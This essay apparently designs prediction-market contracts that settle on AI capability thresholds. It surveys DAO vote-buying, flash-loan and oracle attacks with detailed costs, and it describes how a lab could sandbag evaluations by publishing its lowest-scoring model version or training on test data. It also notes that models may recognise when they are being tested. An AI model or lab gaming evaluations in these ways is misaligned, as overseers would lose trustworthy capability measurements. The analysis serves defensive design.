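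Real voters may be more honest than the table assumes. Buterin points out that Bitcoin's method of confirming transactions has a similar weakness and has survived, perhaps because enough of the people involved are unselfish. This is somewhat reassuring for routine disputes, but relying on it would be unwise when a single vote is worth $2 billion.

### When a falling token deters an attack

UMA relies on its token losing value after a false vote, before the attackers can withdraw. For T, that loss deters bettors only if the price falls by more than 77%, because they would hold $26 million of tokens and could win $20 million. If the price halved, they would lose only $13 million. No fall in price would deter Lab A, because it would lose only $26 million even if the tokens became worthless.

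The token's price will fall only if people conclude that the vote was corrupt, and UMA's supporters never accepted that description of the Ukraine vote. If voters settled T as no by ruling that E had not properly "finished testing", many holders might find the ruling reasonable and keep their tokens. Even if the price did fall, an attacker could profit by shorting the token, and voters who had only borrowed their tokens would not bear the loss.

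Even a large fall may do little to stop individual holders from taking bribes. In *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, Newman (2023) shows that bribing miners, the people who keep blockchains such as Bitcoin running, can cost less than their combined loss from an attack. This is because each small miner barely changes the attack's chance of success, and most of the damage falls on others.

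The same reasoning applies to token holders. Suppose 1,000 people have each staked $40,000 on T, and a false no would cut the token's price by 90%. If the attack succeeded, each holder would lose $36,000 regardless of how they voted. If one holder's vote raises the chance of success by one percentage point, it adds only $360 to that holder's expected loss, so a $400 bribe would be enough to buy the vote. Lab A could bribe 650 holders for $260,000, although together they would lose $23.4 million if the attack succeeded.

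UMA's votes are much more concentrated than that. If 13 holders together had just enough votes for the attack to succeed, each would know that it depended on her and could demand compensation for her whole loss. The bribe could therefore rise from $260,000 to at least $23.4 million, though Lab A would have to approach only 13 people instead of 650.

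## Check whether votes can be borrowed, bought or hidden

Those bribes would go to people who own the tokens they vote with. Past attacks on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) suggest that Lab A may have cheaper options. A DAO is a blockchain project whose token holders vote on its rules and spending. A proposal is often code that runs automatically once it passes, so an attacker who wins a single vote can empty the treasury.

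*SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) examines 28 incidents. Fourteen involved control of a large number of tokens, nine involved misled or inattentive voters, nine involved faulty code, and four involved payment for votes, with some attacks combining several methods. The cases come from published reports and conversations with experts, so bribes that nobody noticed are missing, and paying for votes may be more common than four cases in 28.

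Low turnout makes most such attacks cheaper. Across the 26 DAOs whose voting was measured, holders used an average of only 5% of all tokens in recent votes, so someone with slightly more than 5% could outvote everyone who normally votes. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, reviewed the 28 incidents and counted ten in which an attacker tried to win by acquiring tokens. Five failed, each because a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. In one of the five that succeeded, somebody had a veto but didn't use it.

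### Other people's tokens

Steem is a blockchain that hosts a social network, and its token holders elect 20 "witnesses" to run it. In February 2020 the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun acquired 30% of the tokens, and the witnesses froze them. Each side then tried to elect its own candidates as witnesses. Exchanges including Binance voted on Sun's side with their customers' tokens, and Sun eventually won. Many of his opponents left for Hive, a copy of the blockchain that excluded his tokens.

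The exchanges paid nothing for these votes, but they had to lock the coins, which Steem releases in 13 equal weekly portions, according to *SteemOps* (2021). UMA makes stakers wait only one week to withdraw, so its lock would probably not deter an exchange that held customers' UMA tokens and wanted Lab A's business. Exchanges can hold many votes. *Governance Security*, by the security firm blockful, puts Binance's holding of ARB, the token that governs the Arbitrum network, at more than 800 million. That is about four times what an attacker would need to win a vote there reliably.

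Sun wanted control over decisions, not the contents of a treasury, which makes Steem the closest of these cases to Lab A's position.

In April 2022, an attacker took control of Beanstalk, a project with a digital currency that was supposed to stay at one dollar, by using a flash loan to hold the decisive votes for a single transaction. A flash loan must be repaid within the same transaction in which it is made. Because a blockchain carries out either every step of a transaction or none of them, the loan doesn't go through if the repayment fails, so a lender can safely lend any amount without collateral.

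CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* describes how the attacker first deposited some of Beanstalk's own tokens to gain the right to make proposals. The proposals would hand over Beanstalk's assets under cover of a donation to Ukraine. Halborn explains that a two-thirds majority could carry out a proposal after 24 hours without the usual process. The attacker waited a day, then in a single transaction borrowed about $1 billion, turned it into voting power, passed the proposals, took the assets and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $76 million.

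Beanstalk's program counted the votes an account held at the moment of the count, according to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*. If it had used a record from before the loan, the borrowed money would have given the attacker no votes. The 24-hour wait did not stop the attack because the attacker needed the votes only at the end of it.

A flash loan would not work on T, because UMA's voters seal their votes on one day, open them on another, and then wait a week to withdraw their tokens. But Lab A could take out an ordinary loan. The earlier figure of $26 million assumed that Lab A would win over tokens that voters had already staked. If it stakes new tokens instead, it also enlarges the total, so it needs an amount x, in millions of dollars, for which

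x = 0.65 × (40 + x),

which comes to about $74 million. At 20% interest a year, borrowing that much for two weeks would cost about $570,000. Blocking any result would take only about $22 million of borrowed tokens. Lab A would have to put up security, but it would get this back unless a reviewer confiscated the tokens. Its main difficulty would be finding anyone with that many tokens to lend.

### When nobody is watching

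Build Finance, a DAO that funded crypto projects, lost its treasury in February 2022 to an attacker who needed very few votes. The attacker first proposed taking over the right to create new tokens, but members warned others on Discord and voted the proposal down. The attacker then moved the tokens to another wallet and, according to Crypto News Australia's *Build DAO Loses $470,000 Through ‘Hostile Governance Takeover’*, disabled the bot that announced new proposals.

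The second attempt passed unnoticed. *Who Controls a DAO?* (2022) reports that only about 5,000 of the original 130,000 tokens voted, so less than 4% of the supply was enough to take control. The attacker created more than a billion new tokens, traded them for other people's deposits on public exchanges, and left with about $470,000. Nobody reversed the takeover, and the project called the loss irrecoverable.

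An attacker on another DAO, Synthetify, first tested whether anyone was paying attention. Over two months in 2023, the attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals, and nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then used the next proposal to take the treasury.

Attacks in 2026 have been cheaper still. In August, somebody spent about $951 on enough tokens to control votes at the finance project Term Labs and took roughly $8.5 million, according to Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026). White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, describes an attacker who spent $20,200 on the token of Neutron, a blockchain that had stopped active development in June. The votes gave the attacker control of two applications that held $9.5 million. The attacker moved $1.8 million out before the operators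 of Neutron and a connected blockchain, Cosmos Hub, halted both blockchains. Cosmos Hub was halted for about a day, and its operators took back 1.73 million of its coins during that time.

In October an attacker gained control of Hifi Finance with a last-minute vote, and about $1 million of collateral moved, according to EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*. Feichtinger and colleagues' data from March 2024 already showed the weaknesses: about 2% of Hifi's tokens were being used to vote, nobody had the power to cancel a proposal, and three accounts each held more tokens than all the active voters could use combined. Hifi had a delay of almost two days before each vote and a five-day voting period, but waiting periods help only if somebody is watching and can act. In August 2026, Binance's security team intervened after finding a suspicious proposal aimed at another DAO's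 $1.2 million treasury less than 48 hours before the proposal could take effect, as Faridi (2026) reports in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*.

Lab A couldn't win a false no on T through low turnout alone, because UMA's 65% threshold is a share of all staked tokens. Neutron is a more worrying precedent, because its token became cheap while other people's money stayed in applications that token holders could control. The price of UMA's token is also at a record low, while some of the contracts UMA settles have attracted hundreds of millions of dollars in trading.

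The rescue at Neutron would be hard to repeat for T. Operators could freeze and recover stolen coins, but a false settlement would instead give Lab A time to train more powerful models. Nobody could make the company unlearn what it had learned by the time an investigation ended.

### Code that changes after the vote

In May 2023 an attacker took over Tornado Cash, a service that hides where crypto payments come from, with a proposal that closely resembled one its voters had already accepted. After the voters approved it, the attacker destroyed the approved program and put different code in its place. Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* calls this a "bait and switch".

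The new code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, more than twice the number later cast to undo the damage. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reports that the attacker took 483,000 of the project's tokens and exchanged most of them for about $890,000. The project got its voting system back mainly because the attacker then proposed to return control, which holders approved on 26 May by 517,000 votes to none.

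An independent check of every proposal might have caught the hidden code, but Ronghui Gu, a founder of the security firm CertiK, told Fortune (2023) that such checks are expensive and slow down voting. An attacker could not use this trick on UMA's ruling on T, because voters there choose between answers and don't approve new code. But they also vote on changes to UMA, such as the whitelist of proposers, and one of those changes could contain something they miss. Fixing the oracle for the life of T should therefore include fixing the exact version of its program, with no replaceable parts.

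Tornado Cash also tests UMA's claim that a falling token price deters attackers. Its token fell by about 36% after the attack, less than half of the 77% fall needed to deter bettors from corrupting T. *Скупили голоса — украли $20 миллионов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that BonkDAO's token fell by only 7% when attackers bought up votes and stole $20 million in July 2026. Both tokens had uses besides voting, so UMA's token might fall further.

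### A purchase in plain sight

In July 2024, a group won a vote at Compound, a large lending project, mostly by buying its token, COMP. An investor known as Humpy wanted Compound to place 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, in an investment vault that Humpy's group controlled. Critics called this an attack, while Humpy said it was a way to earn a return for COMP holders.

Humpy's group lost its first attempt by 118,530 votes to 578,660 (Tally, *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP*, 2024), and its second attempt also failed. Its third, Proposal 289, passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636 (Rekt, *The Humpy Dance*).

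Pahari and colleagues traced the winning votes and found that 29 wallets had received about 564,000 COMP from four exchanges over four months. The attackers had borrowed another 118,000 from Compound itself. Members of Compound's forum had suspected that the attackers held about 325,000. More than 80% of the yes votes arrived in the last 34 minutes, which left opponents no time to find more votes. Pahari and colleagues think opponents had also become complacent after winning twice. But about 55,000 more votes opposed Proposal 289 than had opposed the first attempt, so the hidden purchases and the timing seem to explain the result better.

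Compound never handed over the $24 million. Its team threatened to use its emergency powers to install a new voting system that would reduce the power of Humpy, the delegate behind Proposal 289. Humpy cancelled the proposal, and in exchange Compound agreed to distribute 30% of its reserves to people who stake COMP, according to The Defiant. Compound's holders later appointed someone with a veto.

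The yes votes were worth about $33 million at the time, more than the amount at stake. But the group still had the tokens it had bought, and COMP's price rose 6.2% in the day around the settlement. The price of the tokens is therefore a poor guide to what an attack costs. If Lab A bought $74 million of UMA tokens, settled T as no and then sold the tokens at a 36% loss, it would lose about $27 million to save $2 billion.

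### Votes for rent

Lab A might not have to buy or borrow tokens. On the LobbyFi marketplace, holders keep their tokens but hand over the right to vote with them, and LobbyFi sells the combined votes separately for each decision. In April 2025 a user paid 5 ether, about $10,000, for the votes of 19.3 million ARB tokens worth $6.5 million, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*. The buyer used them to support Joseph Schiarizzi for a committee seat that paid 66 ether, and Schiarizzi won. blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025) reports that the votes "helped", but it is unclear whether he would have lost without them.

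That price was about 0.15% of the tokens' value. At the same rate, Lab A could rent the votes of $26 million in staked UMA for $40,000. Colebrander and Nave explain in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* that LobbyFi usually charges 1% of the expected gain when it can identify who benefits. For Lab A, that would be $20 million, more than a typical customer pays but still 1% of what the company would save.

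Colebrander and Nave rate the danger to Arbitrum as moderate. They estimate that a reliable attack would need about 200 million votes, while vote markets and lenders together could supply about 75 million. LobbyFi refuses to sell votes on proposals that it thinks would harm a DAO. But more than 92% of its ARB votes came from one wallet. UMA's votes are concentrated too, so Lab A might not need a marketplace to get them.

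Rented votes matter most when the result is close. One Arbitrum delegate in *DAO Discussion* worries mainly about elections with several candidates, because most yes-or-no proposals pass easily. T would be a yes-or-no question, but people would fight over it, so a few percentage points could decide whether any answer reached 65%.

In 2022 two organisations, Olympus and Frax, openly paid for votes on a decision that would benefit them. Hackers had stolen $80 million from lending pools connected to Tribe DAO, including about $21 million from Olympus and Frax. Tribe's token holders first voted to repay the victims, then narrowly reversed that decision. Olympus and Frax offered holders about $0.10 per token for votes in favour of repayment, more than $9 million in total. The holders approved full repayment in September. Many people would sympathise with Olympus and Frax, but Lab A could buy votes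 the same way, with a similar motive and about 100 times as much money at stake.

blockful tested Arbitrum's defences by renting votes for itself in an election to the Security Council, 12 people who can make emergency changes to the network and veto proposals. It paid 1.4 ether, announced the purchase within minutes, and promised to resign if it won. Delegates who had not yet voted then used their votes to push it out of the six winning places. Entropy, another participant in the DAO, objected that blockful had put Arbitrum's reputation at risk for the sake of a spectacle. blockful replied that it had privately warned the Arbitrum Foundation months earlier, without success.

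The delegates could respond because the count was public and blockful had told them what it was doing. Opponents of Proposal 289 could also see the count, but ran out of time. UMA keeps votes sealed until it is too late to cast more. This prevents an attacker from waiting until the last minute to see how many votes it needs, but also prevents other voters from seeing a bought majority in time to respond.

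The organisers of a 2026 election to another Arbitrum body, the AGV Council, proposed a second vote whenever rented votes had decided who won a seat. T could have a similar rule, but somebody would need to know which votes Lab A had rented. The second vote would also need different voters, because otherwise Lab A could rent the same votes again.

### Payments that nobody can see

LobbyFi's sales are public. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) introduced a hidden alternative called a "dark DAO", in which buyers and sellers trade votes through a program that conceals who they are. Later prototypes run this program inside a protected part of a computer chip, where even the machine's owner can't inspect it. Other voters would see only what looked like ordinary votes from ordinary accounts.

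Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no dark DAO in use, and Colebrander and Nave found no sign of one at Arbitrum. This is only weak reassurance, because dark DAOs are designed to leave no signs. UMA's sealed ballot would not prevent Lab A from using one to buy votes. Voters eventually reveal their votes, so Lab A's program could check that each seller had voted no and then pay. The week-long lock wouldn't help either, since sellers would keep their tokens staked throughout.

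### Questions to ask about any token vote

| Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|
| When does the system count a voter's tokens? | At the moment of voting, so a flash loan would work |
| How long must voters keep their tokens locked? | For less time than an investigation would take |
| How many tokens normally vote, and how does the system treat absent ones? | Few vote, and a majority of those few is enough |
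| How many tokens could somebody buy, borrow or rent in a month? | Enough to force an answer, or to block one |
| Who holds tokens for other people? | An exchange with enough customers' tokens to decide the result |
| Can anyone change the program after voters approve it? | Yes, through a part that its author can replace |
| Who watches for large purchases and new proposals? | Nobody, or a bot that an attacker can switch off |
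| Can opponents respond to late votes? | No, because voting ends at a fixed time or the count stays secret |
| Who can stop a false result, and how quickly? | Nobody, or somebody who depends on an interested company |
| What could a winner keep after a reversal? | Something that nobody can take back, such as six months of AI development |
| Could voters take money in secret? | Yes, and the token's designers have assumed that they won't |

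## Protect the evidence behind the settlement

Lab A would not need any votes if it could falsify the evidence that an honest oracle relies on. If somebody changed the 63 on evaluator E's certificate to 59, one below contract T's threshold, exchange staff and token holders would answer no in good faith, and a data feed would also return no.

### One map and one thermometer

On 15 November 2025, Polymarket traders were betting on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad that day. The resolution source was an online map of the front line by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. Shortly before the settlement, someone edited the map to show Russian troops holding a key intersection, though no other evidence suggested they had advanced. Polymarket paid the traders who had bet yes, and by the next morning the edit was gone. Responsible Statecraft's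 *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that users had put $1.3 million into the market and that some winners stood to make as much as 33,000%, which implies they bought yes at about 0.3 cents a share.

ISW said two days later that nobody had authorised the edit. It then removed a map researcher's name from its website, and an unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired him. ISW did not say who made the edit or why, and did not confirm that it had investigated, so the link to the bets is an inference from the timing, which is itself unclear. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the map showed the capture just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November. ISW dates the edit to the following night, roughly half a day later. If the exchange had published a dated copy of the map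 it relied on, readers could check the timing themselves.

In the Paris case, Polymarket settled bets on the city's highest temperature each day using a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, so a brief spike could decide the result. The reading jumped on 15 April 2026, and a trader who had bet $119 on a temperature above about 18°C made $21,398 in profit, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). There was another spike that month, and Newswav puts the total winnings at $34,000.

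The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the rise on 15 April, and that the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. The trader deleted the account. France's weather service, Météo-France, complained to the police of tampering, citing sensor data and, as quoted by dev.ua, "physical manifestations" on one device. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that a French weather association suspects a betting scam. The police were still investigating when NPR reported the story, and the popular theory that somebody used a hairdryer is speculation.

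Polymarket did not cancel the contracts or refund the losers. It switched to a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, so it still depended on one instrument. Using the median reading from the neighbouring stations that exposed the spike could have prevented the false settlement. If five stations read 16°C and somebody heats one to 22°C, the average rises to 17.2°C but the median stays at 16°C.

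### A reporter with $7 million riding on his post

On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a war correspondent at the Times of Israel, wrote a short post saying that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem and hurt nobody. He did not know that people were using his work to settle bets. Polymarket had a contract on whether an Iranian missile would strike Israel that day. Intercepted missiles did not count, and the contract would settle as "no" if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours. Some traders cited the Israeli military's daily report, which mentioned no strikes, to argue that the explosion came from fragments of an intercepted missile.

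The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) found that about $200,000 was at stake at the end of that day. Bettors added $7 million over the following days, as traders argued about the ruling. Strangers asked Fabian to correct his post, politely at first, and at least one offered him a share of the winnings. Someone calling himself Haim wrote that if he lost his $900,000 bet, he would spend at least as much "to finish" Fabian. He claimed to know where Fabian lived and gave him 90 minutes to change the story.

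Fabian considered giving in, since the detail hardly mattered to his readers, but he expected the demands would never stop. He did not change the post, went to the police and published an account of the threats. Polymarket banned the accounts involved and said it would pass their details to the authorities. The contract was still trading on 16 March, with "yes" the strong favourite.

The contract's design helped make him a target. Because trading continued after he published, the money that depended on his post grew to about 36 times what it had been that evening. The 48-hour rule also meant that holders of "no" only had to make the evidence for a strike look doubtful.

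Fabian told the Post that he would not usually follow up on such a minor blast. That is a reasonable standard for a newspaper, but not for settling $7 million in bets. Exchanges also use ISW's maps to settle bets. ISW says that it "strenuously objects" to this, but an exchange can cite a public web page without permission.

### How a true price misled Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a blockchain platform that let users borrow against the current market value of their holdings. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to drive up the price of Mango's own token, MNGO. This made his holdings appear far more valuable, and he borrowed about $110 million of other users' deposits against them. Prosecutors say he did not intend to repay it. He then used tokens he had taken to vote for a proposal that would let him keep part of the money and spare him prosecution.

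A jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three verdicts on 23 May 2025. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors had not linked the trading closely enough to New York, where they brought the case. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes that the Justice Department could prosecute the two commodities charges again.

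The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved that he made a false statement. Mango's program had measured the actual market value of his collateral, and Mango had no terms of service that required a borrower to repay. Prosecutors appealed in December 2025, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They argue that the word "borrow" implies repayment and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest.

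The ruling does not make manipulation legal wherever a program allows it. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that what Mango's software permitted was no defence for trading that moved prices on other platforms. But the acquittal shows why T needs explicit terms forbidding interference with the evidence. Everyone who supplies evidence should also sign a statement that it is accurate, so that a prosecutor can point to a specific false statement if it is not.

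Eisenberg's vote is also a reason to finish any appeal before paying the winners. At the token's price in early December 2026, somebody could control UMA's vote by buying and staking about $7.6 million of tokens, if the purchases did not raise the price. A trader who used false evidence to win half of T's $20 million, and was paid before the appeal ended, could buy that many tokens and vote to uphold her own payout.

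### What averages and medians buy

The cost of attacking a price feed depends on how far the attacker has to move the price and how much money is available to trade in that market. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, calculate this cost for automated market makers, programs that trade two assets from a shared pool and keep the product of the two amounts constant.

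Suppose a pool holds $10 million and 10 million tokens, so that each token costs $1. To double the price, an attacker buys tokens until the pool holds $14.14 million and 7.07 million tokens. She has paid $4.14 million for tokens that are really worth $2.93 million, and has lost $1.21 million. In general, multiplying the price by r costs

y × (√r + 1/√r − 2),

where y is the number of dollars in the pool at the start.

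Now suppose five such pools each have their own price, and an oracle combines the prices with equal weights. The formula gives the cost of the cheapest attack on an average and on a median:

| Increase in the reported price | Attack on the average | Attack on the median |
|---|---|---|
| Double | $6.1 million | $3.6 million |
| Tenfold | $49 million | $44 million |
| Hundredfold | $203 million | $243 million |

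A small distortion of the average costs more than a small distortion of the median, because all five pools count towards the average, while an attacker can shift the median by moving three. For a large distortion, the attacker can leave four pools almost alone and push the fifth to an absurd price, which raises the average but doesn't move the median.

Evidence such as a temperature or a death toll is different because someone who controls a weather station or a government office can report a wildly false figure as easily as a slightly false one. One captured source is enough to corrupt an average, so the median is the better choice. Contract H could use the median of death counts from a health ministry, hospitals and an outside research team. If the ministry reported 400 deaths and the others reported 1,080 and 1,120, the median would still be 1,080, above H's threshold of 1,000.

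More sources do not always help. Suppose two of the five pools hold $10 million each and the other three hold $100,000 each. If all five have equal weight, an attacker can double the median by moving the three small pools, at a cost of about $36,000. Doing the same to a single large pool would cost $1.21 million. Müller and colleagues prove that the best protection for a median is to weight each pool by its size, which would raise the cost of this attack to about $1.24 million. The equivalent for H would be to give little or no weight to sources that are easy to bribe, however many there are.

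These calculations assume that nobody trades between the pools. If traders can buy in a cheap pool and sell in an expensive one, they quickly bring the prices together. In the model, the average and the median then give the same answer, and the attacker has to move all the pools at once. This protects well against large distortions, but a very small distortion can change how some contracts settle.

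### Ten seconds in every five minutes

Until August 2026, for example, Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract compared a single Chainlink price at the start of each window with another at the end. Pushing the price on Binance could move the Chainlink price too, because traders keep prices on the different exchanges close together. This was possible even though Chainlink combined data from many exchanges and took medians at two stages, which ought to make its price hard to manipulate.

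The push could also be tiny, since Dai and colleagues report that Bitcoin's price changed by only 0.066% from start to finish in the median window. Under the pool formula, the cost of a small push grows with the square of its size, so very small pushes cost almost nothing. In a pool with $1 billion, raising the price by 0.05% would take a purchase of about $250,000 and lose the buyer about $62 before fees. Binance matches buyers with sellers instead of using a pool, so the costs there would differ. Still, the example shows how a contract worth about $105,000 in a typical window could give someone a reason to move a far larger market.

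The researchers combined Binance's records from July 2025 to 8 April 2026 with more than 60 million public blockchain trades in the contract, which launched on 12 February. They split each five-minute window into ten-second slices and compared the last slice with the first 25, both before Polymarket had any such contracts and after the launch. The imbalance between buying and selling in the last slice rose by about 50% relative to the earlier slices.

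The surge was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of windows in which the contract was still close to even with ten seconds left, when a push is most likely to change the winner. A price move caused by real news should not reverse, but in those windows about a quarter of the final move reversed within the next ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the other windows.

The researchers flagged suspicious windows by comparing the final imbalance with normal trading in the same window, without using the contract's price or result. In flagged windows where the odds were close to even and the late orders ran against the slight favourite, the underdog won 65% of the time, compared with 41% in ordinary windows. That doesn't prove manipulation by itself, because a large sale lowers the price whatever the seller's motive.

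Hedging would be an innocent explanation for the late orders, but it fits them poorly. A dealer who had sold yes contracts might buy Bitcoin to limit the loss if its price rose. But the dealer would normally build up that protection during the window, not in one burst at the end, and would need almost none once the result was nearly certain, yet late orders overturned many results that had looked nearly certain. Retail traders lost $7.6 million in the flagged windows, close to the $8.2 million that the suspected manipulators made.

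Dai and colleagues recommend making contracts longer or settling them on an average price. In their mathematical model, orders arrive one at a time, and some come from traders who know Bitcoin's true value. A last-second push can change the result only if the earlier buys and sells have nearly cancelled out. If informed traders place 30% of the orders, the chance of an exact balance falls from 45.5% after two orders to about 15% after ten and 3.5% after thirty. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which settled by the same method, fits this prediction. Its last-second surge was about 7%, with no detectable effect on Bitcoin's price.

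Polymarket later adopted a 60-second average price. Distorting the price for ten seconds moves this average by only a sixth as much. To have the same effect as before, an attacker must either push the price six times as far, which costs about 36 times as much under the pool formula, or keep it distorted for the whole minute while other traders bet against her. After the change, the researchers found no sign that manipulators were spreading their orders across the minute.

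A designer can't rely on this kind of analysis for T, because T settles only once. The Bitcoin contract settled 288 times a day, so the researchers had about 16,000 windows to compare, and Polymarket could fix the rule for later windows.

### Hold the payment and close the trading

Polymarket's map and temperature contracts each relied on a single source. The false evidence had to last a few hours at most, and winners kept their money after it was discovered. Fabian and ISW had never agreed to guard millions of dollars in bets. T's rules can change all of this, although some of the remedies conflict.

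A delay between publication and settlement gives people time to spot false evidence. Even a two-day wait would have outlasted the edit to ISW's map and given Météo-France time to report the Paris spike. The ban on larger training runs would stay in place during the wait. If somebody forged a pass after Lab A's model failed E's test, those two days would cost Lab A about $22 million, at the earlier estimate of $11 million a day.

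But a delay also gives people time to apply pressure. Fabian received Haim's threats five days after publishing, while the ruling was still open. Closing T to trading before E announces its result would stop new bettors from adding to the money at stake. It would do nothing about Lab A's $2 billion, so E's staff also need to be unable to give in. When the tests end, two staff members could sign the full results and immediately send sealed copies to the government and the exchange. After that, no single employee could change the score, even if threatened or bribed. Any later correction should require a published reason and the agreement of someone outside E.

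Unlike Fabian, E would take on the job knowingly. Its contract with the government should pay for security and bar all its staff from trading in T, including those who never handle the results.

The government could also ask two more evaluators to run the same tests and use the median score. If the three scores were 63, 61 and 12, T would settle as yes, and someone would have to explain the 12. This works only if the evaluators are more independent than the Bitcoin exchanges were. If Lab A gave all three the same weakened version of its model, they would honestly report the same false result.

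## Settle capability thresholds when the AI company supplies the evidence

Anyone who tampered with the Paris thermometer had to reach it unnoticed, but Lab A already controls what evaluator E needs. E can test a model only if Lab A hands it over, and E also needs suitable test conditions and records of what the company already knows about the model. Supplying these involves dozens of ordinary business decisions, and Lab A can make each one in its own favour without bribing anybody.

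| What E needs | What Lab A decides | How the decision could help Lab A |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Which version E receives, and when | E tests an older version, or one trained to refuse more requests |
| Test conditions | Computing power, tools and technical help | The model runs out of time on the longest tasks |
| Internal records | Which documents and staff E may consult | E never learns that the model scored 70 in the company's own tests |

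Companies already give outsiders some of this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could read the models' raw reasoning, which companies often hide from customers, and received non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

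### Test 27 models and publish one

Exchanges already settle some contracts on evidence that AI companies help to produce. In one popular series, traders bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month. In Polymarket's 2025 versions, the winner was the company with the highest score on the LMArena leaderboard at a set time, and alphabetical order broke ties.

Visitors to LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena, type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The site turns these votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from their matches. If two models have scores A and B, the chance that the first beats the second is

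1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A lead of 17 points therefore means winning about 52% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

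The 17-point gap between the identical copies was luck, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With 27 identical copies and the same margin, the luckiest would score about 20 points too high on average. The researchers' estimates from simulations are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Most of the researchers also work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. But the experiment with identical copies is simple and hard to dismiss.

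LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that all companies may test several versions of a model before release, and that the bias from choosing the best one "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. According to The Decoder, LMArena also defended such testing as a way to find the version people like most.

LMArena has a point about luck. If a model starts with 2,000 votes and receives 10,000 more, its lucky start counts for only about a sixth of the final score. But a company could release a model two days before a contract settles, leaving little time for new votes. More votes also can't correct for a version tailored to voters' tastes, like the one Meta entered for Llama 4. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please human judges.

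The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. It requires companies to confirm in writing that the model they submit is identical to the one they will release (Arena, 2026). If the two differ, it removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

Lab A wants a low score, so it would use the same trick in reverse. Suppose its model has an independent 63% chance of completing each of E's 100 tasks. The model will still score below 60 about 23% of the time. If Lab A can have four near-identical versions tested and publish only the lowest score, the chance of a published score below 60 rises to about 66%, and with ten versions to about 93%.

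Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit each company to a fixed number of private versions at a time, such as three. The first rule is even more important for T than for the leaderboard. T settles yes if any of Lab A's models completes 60 tasks, so once E publishes every result, testing more versions can only hurt the company, and a rival would want E to test as many as possible. A model with a true success rate of 57% would complete 60 tasks about 31% of the time in one test, but about 77% of the time in at least one of four. T's rules therefore have to fix the number of tests in advance.

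Arena can compare the model it tested with the one the public uses. T also covers models that Lab A never releases, so E needs another way to check. E could calculate a digital fingerprint of the tested model's file, which changes if any number in the file changes, and compare it with the fingerprint of the model Lab A's researchers use. Lab A will update its models often, so T's rules would have to specify how large a change requires a new test.

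Repeated testing also teaches the company what is in the test. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training a model partly on data from the leaderboard raised its success rate on a closely related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Lab A could use such knowledge to train a model that fails E's 100 tasks but does similar research as well as before. E should therefore keep the tasks secret until it has finished testing, and publish their fingerprint beforehand so it can prove later that it didn't change them.

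### When the model knows it is a test

The system cards that developers publish with new models contain evidence that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. A model that does so may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, and evaluators can't always tell whether this has happened.

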